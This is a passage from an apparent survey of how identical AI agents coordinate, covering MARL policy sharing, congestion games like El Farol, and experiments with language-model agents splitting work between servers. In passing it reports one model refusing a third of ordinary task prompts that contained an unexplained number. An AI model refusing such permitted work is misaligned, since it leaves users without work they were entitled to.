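| Splitting | 8 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Splitting | 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Matching | 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Matching | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
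| Matching | 8 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Matching | 16 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The shared policy earns the highest possible reward in the matching game. In the splitting game it earns 1/*n*, the lowest possible reward, which agents get when they all choose the same action.

Separate policies score highest in the splitting game, but with sixteen agents they do no better than random choice in either game, so they seem to have learned almost nothing. Training was short and used a simple algorithm, so longer training might produce real specialists.

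### Numbering the agents

The simplest remedy is to keep one shared network and add each agent's number as an input. In principle, the network can then compute a different policy for each agent.

Fu and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places. One has to step aside while the other crosses, and the penalty grows with the time they spend far from their goals. The best possible score is −0.48. Numbered agents and agents with separate policies both reached it, while a shared policy without numbers scored −0.64. Two value-decomposition methods, QMIX and QPLEX, scored −1.18 and −1.48.

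Numbering the agents also helped in StarCraft, a battle game in which the agents control units fighting a computer opponent. On a map with five units against six, numbered agents with a shared policy won 89% of matches, compared with 44% for agents with separate policies and 35% for agents with a plain shared policy. On one of the ten maps, the plain shared policy did slightly better than the numbered one. Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the network some information about which agent it is controlling.

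But in the splitting game above, numbered agents did worse than chance. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which training changes the weights. If two agents see nearly the same thing but need to act differently, their gradients pull the shared weights in opposite directions.

To test this explanation, Tessera and colleagues removed the observations and gave each agent only its number as input. The agents did better, and the conflict nearly disappeared. Teams of up to 32 numbered agents also came close to the best possible reward in a one-round version of the game, which has no previous choices to observe.

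Agents need observations for most tasks, so Tessera and colleagues propose a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. It receives only an agent's number and produces that agent's policy, which receives the observations. In a task where four agents had to collect different pieces of food, this worked as well as separate policies, while ordinary numbered agents struggled. On StarCraft-style maps that suit uniform behaviour, it did about as well as a shared policy. The hypernetwork needs more weights than the alternatives for a small team, but its size hardly grows as the team does.

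Numbers also tie the policy to a particular team. A network trained on agents 1 to 4 was not trained on a number 5. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related problem in transformers, networks that can process a whole team as a sequence. If an agent's identity depends on its place in the sequence, moving the agent changes its identity.

Agents that share a network can sometimes use their ordinary observations to act differently, without needing a number to tell them apart. Amir and colleagues found that the advantage of separate networks disappeared when agents with a shared network could sense one another well enough. The agents moved around a space, so they had different positions to observe, whereas two agents in the XOR game have no such difference to observe.

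### Separate policies

With separate networks, agents can learn to choose different actions without being told who is who. Tossing fair coins is an unstable equilibrium, as it was for the two taxis. Randomness in training soon makes one agent favour A or B, and each agent then gains by moving further from the other. Fu and colleagues proved that agents trained this way can reach the optimum of 1.

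Which agent ends up on A depends on the starting weights and on luck, so agent 1 from one training run may clash with agent 2 from another. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that other-play discourages such arbitrary splits.

The entropy bonus, a common training setting, also affects whether agents split. It rewards agents for choosing randomly so that they keep exploring. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) examines a game in which Alice can give up some reward to help Bob guess which of two pets is the right one. With a small bonus, the agents settle on an arbitrary code that a stranger wouldn't know. With a large bonus, Bob guesses too randomly for Alice's help to be worth the reward she gives up, so she takes a small safe reward instead. No setting of the bonus leads them to the best plan that strangers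 could share.

The main drawback of separate policies is that each network learns from only one agent's experience. In Fu and colleagues' tests on a StarCraft map with six units against eight, agents with separate policies won 11% of matches, compared with 88% for numbered agents. Separate policies did better in small football teams, winning 92% of attempts at an easy counter-attack, compared with 80% for numbered agents. Fu and colleagues suggest trying separate policies when there are few agents.

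For teams of language models, the choice between a shared policy and separate ones is usually less stark, because the developer gives each agent a different prompt describing its role, so even copies of one model have different inputs. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) calls a single shared policy the predominant approach in such systems.

Separate training can still help. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) tests this with two agents built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, one that searches for information and one that writes the answer. The agents either share a small set of extra weights or each have their own. The shared weights did slightly better early in training, perhaps because each role benefited from the other's practice, but the separate weights finished ahead. Separate training does need some care with the amount of data. *When Does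 Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) points out that a role that produces more training samples may also receive more updates, unless the developer adjusts the size of each batch.

Interchangeable agents can still need different policies. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a formal test of whether agents are interchangeable. Two agents are of the same type if one can take the other's place, with suitable relabelling, without changing the value of any possible set of policies. Agents can fail this test even when they share a reward. The two agents in the XOR game pass it, so either could take either role, but they still need different policies.

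### Updating in turn

Agents with separate policies can still lower their shared reward if they all learn at once. Suppose two agents in the XOR game each choose A 60% of the time, which earns them 0.48. Each would gain by choosing B more often. If both cut their probability of A to 30%, they earn only 0.42. If only agent 1 does this, they earn 0.54. Agent 2 now does better by choosing A more often, and if it raises its probability to 90%, they earn 0.66.

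Kuba and colleagues developed two methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, in which agents update one at a time in a random order. Each agent accounts for the updates others have already made and limits the size of its own. Kuba and colleagues proved that the exact version of this procedure never lowers the team's expected reward and leads to a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may still be poor, and the proof doesn't fully cover the practical methods because they only approximate the exact procedure.

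Both methods outperformed those that shared parameters on simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, and the gap grew with the number of agents. On three StarCraft maps, every method, including one with a shared policy, won all its matches, so those tests could not show an advantage.

*Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) argues that limiting every agent's policy to the same amount of change can slow learning, because some agents have more to gain from a large change than others. It proposes a shared limit for the team, so that some agents can change more.

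### Acting in turn

Agents can also choose their actions in turn. The first agent chooses an action and announces it, the second chooses in response, and so on. Researchers call such policies autoregressive. In the XOR game, agent 1 can toss a coin to choose its action and agent 2 can take the other one, so the team always earns 1 without fixing in advance who does what.

Fu and colleagues tested this with four agents and four jobs, where 24 of the 256 joint actions put everyone on a different job. Agents with separate policies learned one of these assignments and always used it. Agents that acted in turn learned all 24, which makes them more adaptable. In the bridge game, the agent that chose first sometimes crossed and sometimes waited, and its partner responded correctly each time.

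In StarCraft, two soldiers that chose their actions one after the other learned to stand still and take turns shooting. Their enemy ran towards whichever soldier had just fired, so it kept turning round and never reached either. Fu and colleagues did not see this strategy from agents that chose their actions independently.

The drawback is that every agent has to wait for the agents before it and receive their choices. Fu and colleagues also found that learning was slower, especially in large teams. Patil and colleagues object that identical agents must first agree on an order, which is the problem the agents were trying to solve.

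If the agents have distinct labels, a public coin flip can produce the same mixture without waiting. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves this for the XOR game, where independent policies can't produce a 50/50 mixture of the two solutions.

### Rewarding difference and learning roles

Some methods encourage agents to specialise during training. CDS gives an agent extra reward when its behaviour reveals which agent it is. RODE learns a set of roles and assigns agents to them. DiCo keeps the difference between the agents' policies at a level chosen in advance. Other methods change how much of a network the agents share. SePS groups agents by their behaviour in a trial phase and gives each group its own network, while Kaleidoscope lets each agent use a different part of one network.

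Neither CDS nor RODE consistently did better than numbered agents. In Fu and colleagues' football tests, CDS scored in about 85% of attempts at a simple passing move, compared with 43% for numbered agents. In a hard counter-attack, CDS scored in about 35% of attempts, compared with 68% for numbered agents. RODE did better than numbered agents on one StarCraft map (97% to 84%) and worse on another (66% to 100%).

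These methods share a weakness because difference is only sometimes useful. A bonus for being different would also reward drivers for using different sides of the road. DiCo avoids an open-ended bonus, but the designer has to choose the right amount of difference. Tessera and colleagues found this hard with more than two agents.

Different policies can also clash more often than identical ones. If one agent chooses A 90% of the time and its partner chooses A 60% of the time, they clash 58% of the time. Two agents that each choose A half the time clash only 50% of the time. A designer should therefore check how often the agents clash, as well as whether their policies differ.

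### Ranking agents by random numbers

Angluin's proof implies that copies of an agent with identical inputs need randomness to act differently. Sampling actions provides randomness, but the agents don't know what the others have drawn. Patil and colleagues instead build the random ranking mentioned earlier into the policy, and every agent broadcasts its number before it acts.

The shared network uses this ranking through attention, a mechanism that controls how much each piece of information affects the output. Each agent ignores teammates with lower numbers than its own, so the agent with the highest number considers only the available tasks, while the agent with the lowest number also considers every teammate. Copies of the network therefore process different information even if their surroundings look identical, and can learn to choose different jobs. The agents need only one round of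 broadcasts and can all act at the same time.

Patil and colleagues tested the method on the XOR game with two agents and two actions. They also trained two agents to choose different actions from a set of three, then added a third agent without further training. In the table, "greedy" agents take their most probable action, and "sampled" agents choose an action at random according to their policy's probabilities.

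| Method | Two agents, greedy | Two agents, sampled | Two to three agents, greedy | Two to three agents, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six methods without ranking or turns | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Multi-Agent Transformer (acts in turn) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Random ranking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstructured noise instead of ranking | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |

Random ranking and acting in turn both solve the two-agent game every time. Random ranking also solved the three-agent game when Patil and colleagues trained it on three agents. The noise in the last row is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It does no better than having no ranking, because random changes inside each agent don't determine which agent should take which action.

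The team fails when a third agent joins, even though three agents choosing at random would succeed 22% of the time. The pair had probably learned a rule like "take A if nobody outranks you, and otherwise take B". Under this rule, two of the three agents are outranked, so both take B and the team always fails. The ranking still distinguishes all three agents, but this rule gives them only two roles.

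The method worked much better with new team sizes in tasks where agents move around. A policy trained on four agents worked for teams of two to eight, both when the agents had to cover a set of landmarks and when they had to collect food. Two other methods that can handle different team sizes did much worse. In the food task, however, the same network did about as well without the ranking. The agents were in different places with food appearing around them, so they already differed enough to split up.

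In StarCraft, Patil and colleagues trained agents on a map with five units per side and tested them on one with eight. With random ranking, the agents won 50% of matches on the eight-unit map. Without the ranking, or with dropout in its place, they won none. On the original map, however, the agents with ranking won 83% of matches, while the other versions won them all. Patil and colleagues argue that agents trained without the ranking rely on differences in their surroundings, which change on a new map. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single pair of maps.

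The agents draw new numbers at every step, so their roles can change each time. In a task where switching roles halfway wastes work, drawing once and keeping the ranking would make more sense.

Agents that have a ranking must still learn how to use it, which can be difficult. With five agents and five actions, only 3.8% of random joint choices put every agent on a different action, and training failed even when Patil and colleagues adjusted the reward to guide it. If the jobs are known in advance, the designer can skip this part of training and write a rule that assigns jobs by rank.

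## Spreading many agents over limited capacity

Many groups need only roughly the right number of agents on each option, rather than a different role for every member, as when drivers divide between two roads or programs send their work to two servers. Game theorists call such problems congestion games, because each option becomes less attractive as more agents choose it. The agents often belong to different owners who never meet, so nobody can number them or train them together.

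### The El Farol problem

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes the best-known congestion game, in which 100 people each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that has Irish music on Thursdays. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. Nobody knows the others' plans, only how many people came in past weeks.

Each person should go to the bar if they expect fewer than 60 people and stay at home if they expect more. But no forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, they all stay at home and it is empty.

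If everyone expects the same attendance as last week, and 35 people came last week, all 100 come this week. They all stay at home the next week and all come again the week after. Average attendance is 50, not far from 60, but nobody has a good evening.

Arthur simulated 100 agents and gave each a random handful of several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" and "the same as five weeks ago". Each agent followed whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. On average, 60% of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 people and 40% predicted more, although individual agents kept changing rules. Regular cycles in attendance soon disappeared because agents that detected one acted on it. Zambrano (2004) showed mathematically that attendance in Arthur's simulation resembles attendance under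 the game's mixed equilibria.

Attendance can average about 60 even if the agents learn nothing. Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol* that about 60% of all possible forecasts are below 60, so an agent with a randomly chosen rule goes to the bar about 60% of the time. A hundred such agents will therefore average about 60. Keeping attendance close to 60 every week is harder.

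### Measuring the waste

If *A* people come to a bar with room for *L*, the gap between *A* and *L* is the number of empty places or of people too many. Challet and colleagues measure waste by the average of the squared gap, which has two parts:

average of (*A* − *L*)² = variance of *A* + (average of *A* − *L*)²

The first part, the variance, measures how much attendance swings from week to week. The second is zero if average attendance equals the bar's capacity, and then all the waste comes from the variance.

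If all 100 people predict attendance by copying last week's figure, the gap between attendance and the capacity of 60 is 40 in one week and 60 in the next, so the average squared gap is 2,600. If each person instead went with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the average squared gap would be 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The typical gap, measured as the square root of that average, is about 51 people in the first case and 5 in the second.

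The difference comes from correlation, which is 1 if two agents always make the same choice, 0 if their choices are unrelated, and negative if they tend to differ. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the formula for *N* agents that each go with probability *p*, where every pair has correlation *ρ*:

variance of *A* = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 between their choices makes the variance in attendance almost eleven times as large as it would be if they chose independently. Agents that reason alike from a shared history make positively correlated choices, since they all decide to go after the same quiet week. Better reasoning doesn't reduce the variance if it leads them all to the same conclusion.

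The formula also shows that a group can do better than independent coin tosses only if its members' choices are negatively correlated. The variance is zero when *ρ* equals −1/(*N* − 1), which a planner could achieve by picking exactly 60 of the 100 people at random each week.

### When different strategies beat coin tossing

Agents can sometimes reach a negative correlation without a planner. The evidence comes from the minority game, which the physicists Challet and Zhang introduced as a simpler version of the bar problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players choose between two sides, and everyone on the less popular side wins a point. With 301 players, at most 150 can win.

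The players know only which side won each of the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every possible record of those rounds. With a memory of three rounds, there are 8 possible records and therefore 2⁸, or 256, strategies. Each player receives a few strategies at random, tracks how often each would have won, and plays the one that would have won most often.

*The minority game* (Kets, 2007) reviews the many simulations that followed. For a given number of strategies per player, the waste depends on the ratio of possible records to players. The table shows three cases, each with 301 players and two strategies per player.

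| Memory | Possible records per player | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.01 | Much more than with coin tosses |
| 7 rounds | 0.43 | Less than with coin tosses |
| 15 rounds | 109 | About the same as with coin tosses |

Every strategy has an opposite, which gives the opposite choice for every record. If equal numbers of players follow a strategy and its opposite, their choices cancel out. When players have a short memory, there are so few distinct strategies that a large crowd uses whichever has done well lately, and hardly anyone uses its opposite. When they have a very long memory, there are so many strategies that the players' choices are almost unrelated. At intermediate memory lengths, enough players hold opposite strategies to make the split more even than it would be if everyone chose at random.

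In a group this large, it is hard to do much better than tossing coins. If 301 players toss fair coins, about 144 of them win on average, so a perfect split would add only six winners. If players herd onto the same option, nearly all of them can lose.

Two changes to how players learn reduce the waste. When memory is short, sometimes ignoring their highest-scoring strategy helps because players then don't all react at once. Accounting for their own effect on the result also helps. A player normally scores an unused strategy as if playing it would have left the result unchanged, but one extra player can turn a narrow minority into a majority. Players who allow for this settle into a stable split of 150 and 151.

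Challet and Zhang also tried to improve the players by periodically replacing the worst one with a copy of the best. This reduced waste as long as a copy could receive one new strategy at random. With exact copies, the whole population eventually descended from one player. Challet and Zhang report "tremendous waste" in that case, even though the copies kept separate scores and could still make different choices. A company does much the same thing when it tests several agents and then deploys thousands of copies of the best one.

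### How people do it

Economists have studied how people handle a similar problem, the market-entry game. Suppose 20 people each decide whether to enter a market. Anyone who stays out earns 1, and anyone who enters earns 1 + 2(8 − *m*), where *m* is the number of entrants. In a pure equilibrium, seven or eight people enter. A ninth entrant would earn −1, less than the 1 from staying out.

Kets reports that people in such experiments quickly come close to the equilibrium number without talking, a result that economists have described as "magical", even though most individuals don't play equilibrium strategies. In related experiments on choosing between roads, some people switch after a traffic jam, while others stay because they expect everyone else to switch. Each response works only because other people respond the opposite way. Kets also cites a market-entry experiment by Erev and Rapoport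 in which telling people about one another's choices could lower their average earnings.

As with the two power stations, the equilibrium isn't the best result for the group. In the example above, the group earns 20 in total if eight people enter and 52 if only four do. These experiments are not evidence that people left alone will find the highest total.

### Nine agents and two servers

Researchers can give all the language model agents in a group exactly the same information, which is almost impossible with people. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) use this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* to measure how much work a group loses when its members respond alike.

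In their main test, nine agents each have one unfinished job and one round left before the deadline. Server A can process six jobs in that round and server B can process two. If too many agents choose a server, a lottery decides whose jobs it processes. If *m* agents choose A and the other 9 − *m* choose B, the group completes

min(*m*, 6) + min(9 − *m*, 2)

jobs. The most it can complete is eight, so one job will fail whatever the agents do.

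If each agent chooses A with the same probability *p*, the number who choose A varies from group to group. Ezaki and colleagues found that the expected total is highest when *p* is about 0.74. The table shows how often each split occurs at that probability.

| Agents on A | Agents on B | Jobs completed | Probability when *p* = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 7% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 21% |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 30% |
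| 6 | 3 | 8 | 24% |
| 5 or fewer | 4 or more | 7 or fewer | 18% |

The average is 7.40 jobs, which is this game's independent-choice benchmark. The group completes all eight jobs just over half the time.

Agents that care only about their own jobs would choose A slightly more often. When every agent chooses A with probability 0.74, a request to A succeeds 86% of the time and a request to B only 71%, so each agent prefers A. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent chooses A with probability 0.81, requests to either server succeed 81% of the time, and the group completes 7.29 jobs on average.

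A planner can do better by sending seven agents to A and two to B. No agent then has a reason to move. An agent on A succeeds with probability 6/7, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved to B, and an agent on B is already certain to succeed. Sending six to A and three to B also completes eight jobs, but it isn't stable, because an agent on B could raise its chances from 2/3 to 6/7 by switching.

| How the agents choose | Jobs completed |
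|---|---|
| Planned split, seven on A and two on B | 8 |
| Independently, with the best shared probability (0.74) | 7.40 |
| Mixed equilibrium (0.81) | 7.29 |
| Everyone chooses A | 6 |

The last row is not an equilibrium, because each agent on A has a 2/3 chance of success and any one of them could be certain of success by moving to B. So selfishness can't explain why a group would do this.

### The same good news for everyone

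The full simulation began with 16 agents and lasted four rounds. Server A was down at first and recovered in the third round, but the agents' status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as unavailable. The agents couldn't communicate, and each had instructions to complete its own job.

Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first three rounds so that every group started from the same position. In the third round, the script sent one agent to A, where its job succeeded. The nine agents that still had jobs to do then made the final choice themselves. They knew that A might have recovered and that it would stay up if it had. In some groups they also saw a record of the successful job, which proved that A was working.

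The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used 24 groups for each model and condition.

| Model | Jobs completed without the record | Jobs completed with the record | Choices with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 215 of 216 for A |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 216 of 216 for A |
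| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 216 of 216 for A |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 212 of 216 for A, 4 refusals |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 147 of 216 for B |

Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A. Gemini's agents used both servers but sent most of their requests to the smaller one. No model reached 7.40, which agents would achieve by choosing independently with a well-chosen probability.

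The good news was true and relevant, and it nearly tripled the number of jobs that Sol's groups completed. It made little difference to the other models' results or made them worse. Without it, Luna and Haiku already sent about half of their requests to A, which happened to spread the work fairly well.

These agents all had the same probability of giving any particular answer. They weren't following a crowd, since none of them could see what the others chose. Ezaki and colleagues checked this by estimating a model's answer probabilities from eleven groups and using them to predict the twelfth, assuming that agents choose independently. Where the choices varied at all, the predicted averages were off by only about 0.06 jobs.

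The probabilities could depend on trivial details. In an earlier run, when the status report was short, Luna's agents sent 74% of their requests to A and completed 7.33 jobs. When the same facts were in a longer layout, they sent 98% to A and completed 6.17. The first result is almost as good as the benchmark, but a designer could hardly rely on it.

Telling the agents how many others were competing didn't fix the problem. Haiku's agents still chose A every time. Luna's chose A more often with one layout and less often with the other. In the same group's earlier study of route choice, warning agents that other drivers might follow the same advice also failed to clear the congestion, because every agent received the warning and reacted in the same way.

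Recent traffic figures had a similar effect in a version where both servers worked from the start. Luna's agents could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In every one of the 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A, the ten it rejected moved to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. They behaved like 100 bar-goers who copy last week's figure. Jobs waited 1.25 rounds on average, compared with 0.83 when the agents couldn't see the figures and 0.5 under a perfect plan.

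Hiding the figures would be a poor general remedy, however. After server A had failed and recovered, agents could learn from the same kind of figures that it was working again. In one set of tests, Haiku's agents missed 20% of their deadlines with the figures and 74% without them. A group may need shared information to find out what capacity is available and a separate way to divide that capacity among its members.

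### Identical numbers and distinct numbers

That something else can be just a random number. Ezaki and colleagues added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so the two sets of prompts were identical and differed only in how they were grouped.

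| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Distinct numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 with identical numbers and 158 times with distinct ones. Gemini's agents chose it 142 and 144 times. Average demand for each server therefore hardly changed, and the whole gain came from spreading that demand more evenly within each group.

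Sol's result with identical numbers is close to what perfectly correlated choices would give. A group that always chose unanimously, and chose A 74% of the time, would complete 0.74 × 6 + 0.26 × 2 = 4.96 jobs on average. In the experiment, 17 of Sol's 24 groups sent everyone to A, and the other seven sent most agents to B and completed between two and four jobs.

In a separate test, Sol's agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7, but chose it two thirds of the time when it was higher, although nobody had told them to use the number this way. Haiku's agents ignored the number, and Luna's barely used it. Opus refused a third of the requests that included a number. A developer therefore has to test each model to find out whether it will use a difference between agents.

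Explicit rules worked better for Haiku. Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and let the rest decide for themselves. The number of jobs completed rose from 6.00 to 7.33 for Haiku's groups but fell from 6.25 to 5.25 for Luna's, because more than half of Luna's free agents also chose B. When the researchers also told the remaining agents to choose A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs.

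Even if every agent obeys the rule, eight jobs aren't guaranteed when each agent sees only its own number, because how many agents draw below 0.22 varies by chance. The 7.46 is slightly above the benchmark of 7.40 only because these groups had lucky draws. If the agents could see one another's numbers, they could rank themselves and send exactly two to B. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinator that assigns jobs one at a time and tracks the remaining capacity, but they have not tested one.

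### When crowding costs nothing

A unanimous choice does no harm if the chosen server has room for everyone. Suppose *n* jobs remain, the servers can process *a* and *b* jobs per round, and there are *h* rounds left. If every agent keeps choosing A, Ezaki and colleagues calculate the number of jobs lost as

min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*)

The first term is what both servers could finish in time, and the second is what A could finish alone.

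| Setting | Both servers | A alone | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, capacities 6 and 2, one round | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| The same, but A's capacity is 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| The same as the first row, but only six jobs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The same as the first row, but two rounds | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Haiku's agents chose A every time in all four settings, and their losses matched the formula exactly. Luna's agents also lost nothing in the last two settings. When A's capacity was 3, they chose it 91% of the time and lost 1.25 jobs on average. In that setting, the good news clearly reduced the number of jobs they completed, from 4.71 to 3.75.

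Besides checking whether agents in a team make the same choice, the designer needs to know how much work will arrive at each server before the deadline and how much that server can process. Adding capacity or allowing a second attempt may be easier than making the agents choose differently.

### Identifiers as dice

Sol's use of an unexplained number fits a wider pattern. A study from the month before, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), found that models will use almost any number in their prompt as a source of randomness.

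The agents in this study worked in groups of four, and each decided whether to participate in an unspecified activity. The group's loss was (*f* − 1/3)², where *f* is the fraction of agents that participated. The loss is lowest, at 0.007, when exactly one agent participates. If each agent participates independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056. If all four always make the same choice and participate a third of the time, the average loss is 0.222.

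Each prompt included an identifier, a long string of digits and letters with no bearing on the task. The string can be read as a number, and dividing it by the largest possible value gives a fraction between 0 and 1. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually participated when this fraction was below 1/3. GPT-5.4 mini tended to participate when the number was divisible by 3. The researchers inferred these rules from the models' choices and make no claim about how the models compute them. They also ran three models without step-by-step reasoning, and in that mode none of the three followed either rule.

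This is a sensible way to make a random choice if every agent has its own random identifier. The table shows the average loss when that was the case and when it wasn't.

| What each agent saw | GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|
| Its own random identifier or number | 0.041 to 0.051 |
| One random identifier shared by the group | 0.21 and 0.19 |
| Its own identifier, starting with the time of creation | 0.385 and 0.368 |

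With a shared identifier, agents still participated about a third of the time, so checking their average behaviour would not have revealed a problem. But 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% for independent choices. Both models' groups lost more than they would have if nobody had ever participated (0.111).

The third row shows that distinct identifiers aren't always enough. Many databases use identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so those created at the same moment share their leading digits. The later digits differ but barely affect the fraction. In this test every agent's fraction was about 1/157, which is below 1/3, so nearly all of the agents participated.

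Ezaki and colleagues also told the agents to participate "at random and independently of the other agents". With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. Giving each agent a private random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna participated if and only if their number was below 1/3. Having ordinary code draw a fresh number for each agent is therefore safer than asking the models to be random.

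Using models from different companies may not help either. When the researchers compared answers to the same identifiers, Sol and the Gemini models agreed 91% to 95% of the time, while independent choices would agree 53% of the time. They haven't tested groups that mix these models, but two models that apply the same rule to the same input make the same choice, so mixing them spreads agents no better than using one.

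### Why diversity helps some groups and hurts others

So far, differences between agents have mostly helped because they kept the agents' choices from moving together, which reduces the variance of demand. Lower variance doesn't correct the other part of the waste, which arises when average demand doesn't match capacity. This distinction helps explain two studies that seem to count against smarter or more varied agents.

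Mori and Johnson had three or four language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to request a limited resource. With four agents and capacity for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds on average.

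Mori and Johnson warn that their 43 runs differed in group size, capacity, the personalities assigned to the agents and the way randomness entered the agents' choices, as well as in model size. They report no significance tests for the comparison. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026.

The coin-toss figure is also a hard standard because the scoring rule didn't penalise overload itself. Agents earned a point for requesting the resource when there was room or for staying out when there wasn't. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium of that game, each agent requests the resource 65% of the time and the system is overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore behaved much as self-interested players would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

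The assigned personalities had a bigger effect than model size. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about the same as if each had chosen at random with the right probability. Agents told that patterns repeat overloaded it in 81% of rounds, and optimists in 89%. Agents told to do the opposite of what most people do still overloaded it in 70% of rounds, because giving every agent the same instruction to be different doesn't make them different from each other.

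In the second study, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) reports that diversity itself can be harmful. Johnson built seven agents from six very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters each. Each model read recent demand as a string of digits and predicted the next digit, and a program turned the prediction into a probability of requesting the resource. In some versions the agents also learned from their results. Diverse models and learning led to more overload than in the simplest group when the resource had room for fewer than half of the agents, and to less when it had room for more than half.

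But the simplest group, which Johnson labels "identical" models, contained no language models. Johnson calculated its results from coin tosses with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The coin tosses were therefore adjusted to the capacity, which the other agents didn't know. In one of the diverse groups, only three or four agents requested the resource on average, even when there was room for more.

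The table gives a simple calculation of how much this could matter. It compares seven coins matched to the capacity with seven fair coins, which send half of the agents on average regardless of capacity.

| Room for | Overload with matched coins | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 of 7 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 of 7 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 of 7 | 36% | 6% |

The fair coins reproduce the pattern Johnson found, doing worse below half and better above it, without any diversity or learning. In the last row their overload is low, but they use the capacity inefficiently, leaving one or two of the five places empty on average. The study therefore gives good evidence that agents do badly when their average demand doesn't adjust to the capacity, but much weaker evidence that diversity is the cause.

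Johnson suggests that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software. That would work if the software had each car request a charger with probability 2/7. If it were deterministic and made the same choice for every car, all seven could arrive at once.

One of Johnson's comparisons isolates the effect of correlation. When agents could sense one another and join others with a similar tendency to follow or oppose their model's prediction, they usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. With room for two, this grouping reduced overload by about 12 percentage points compared with the same agents acting alone. The two groups tended to cancel each other out, like opposite strategies in the minority game, so fewer requests arrived together.

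Copies of a single model can also start to behave differently if they have different experiences. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents running GPT-4o at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could move one step at a time, message others nearby and write short notes to themselves for the next step. The bar became uncomfortable with 12 or more agents inside, but only the agents inside could tell. None of the agents were told this limit or given a goal.

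The number of agents in the bar rose gradually and, across ten runs, tended to settle slightly above 12, so the bar was usually a little too crowded. Agents inside chose to stay put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. One agent repeatedly stepped outside to make room for the others. The agents were in different places, had different notes and took time to arrive, so attendance did not swing violently, as it does when everybody decides at once from the same figures.

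## Who gets the worse role, and how to share it

Two agents can do different jobs and get the same payoff. If both jobs in the splitting game were worth 2, either split would give each agent 2, and neither would mind which job it got. One agent does worse only because job A is worth 3 and job B is worth 1. Coordination games such as the battle of the sexes can also have unequal payoffs.

### Gaps between agents and swings over time

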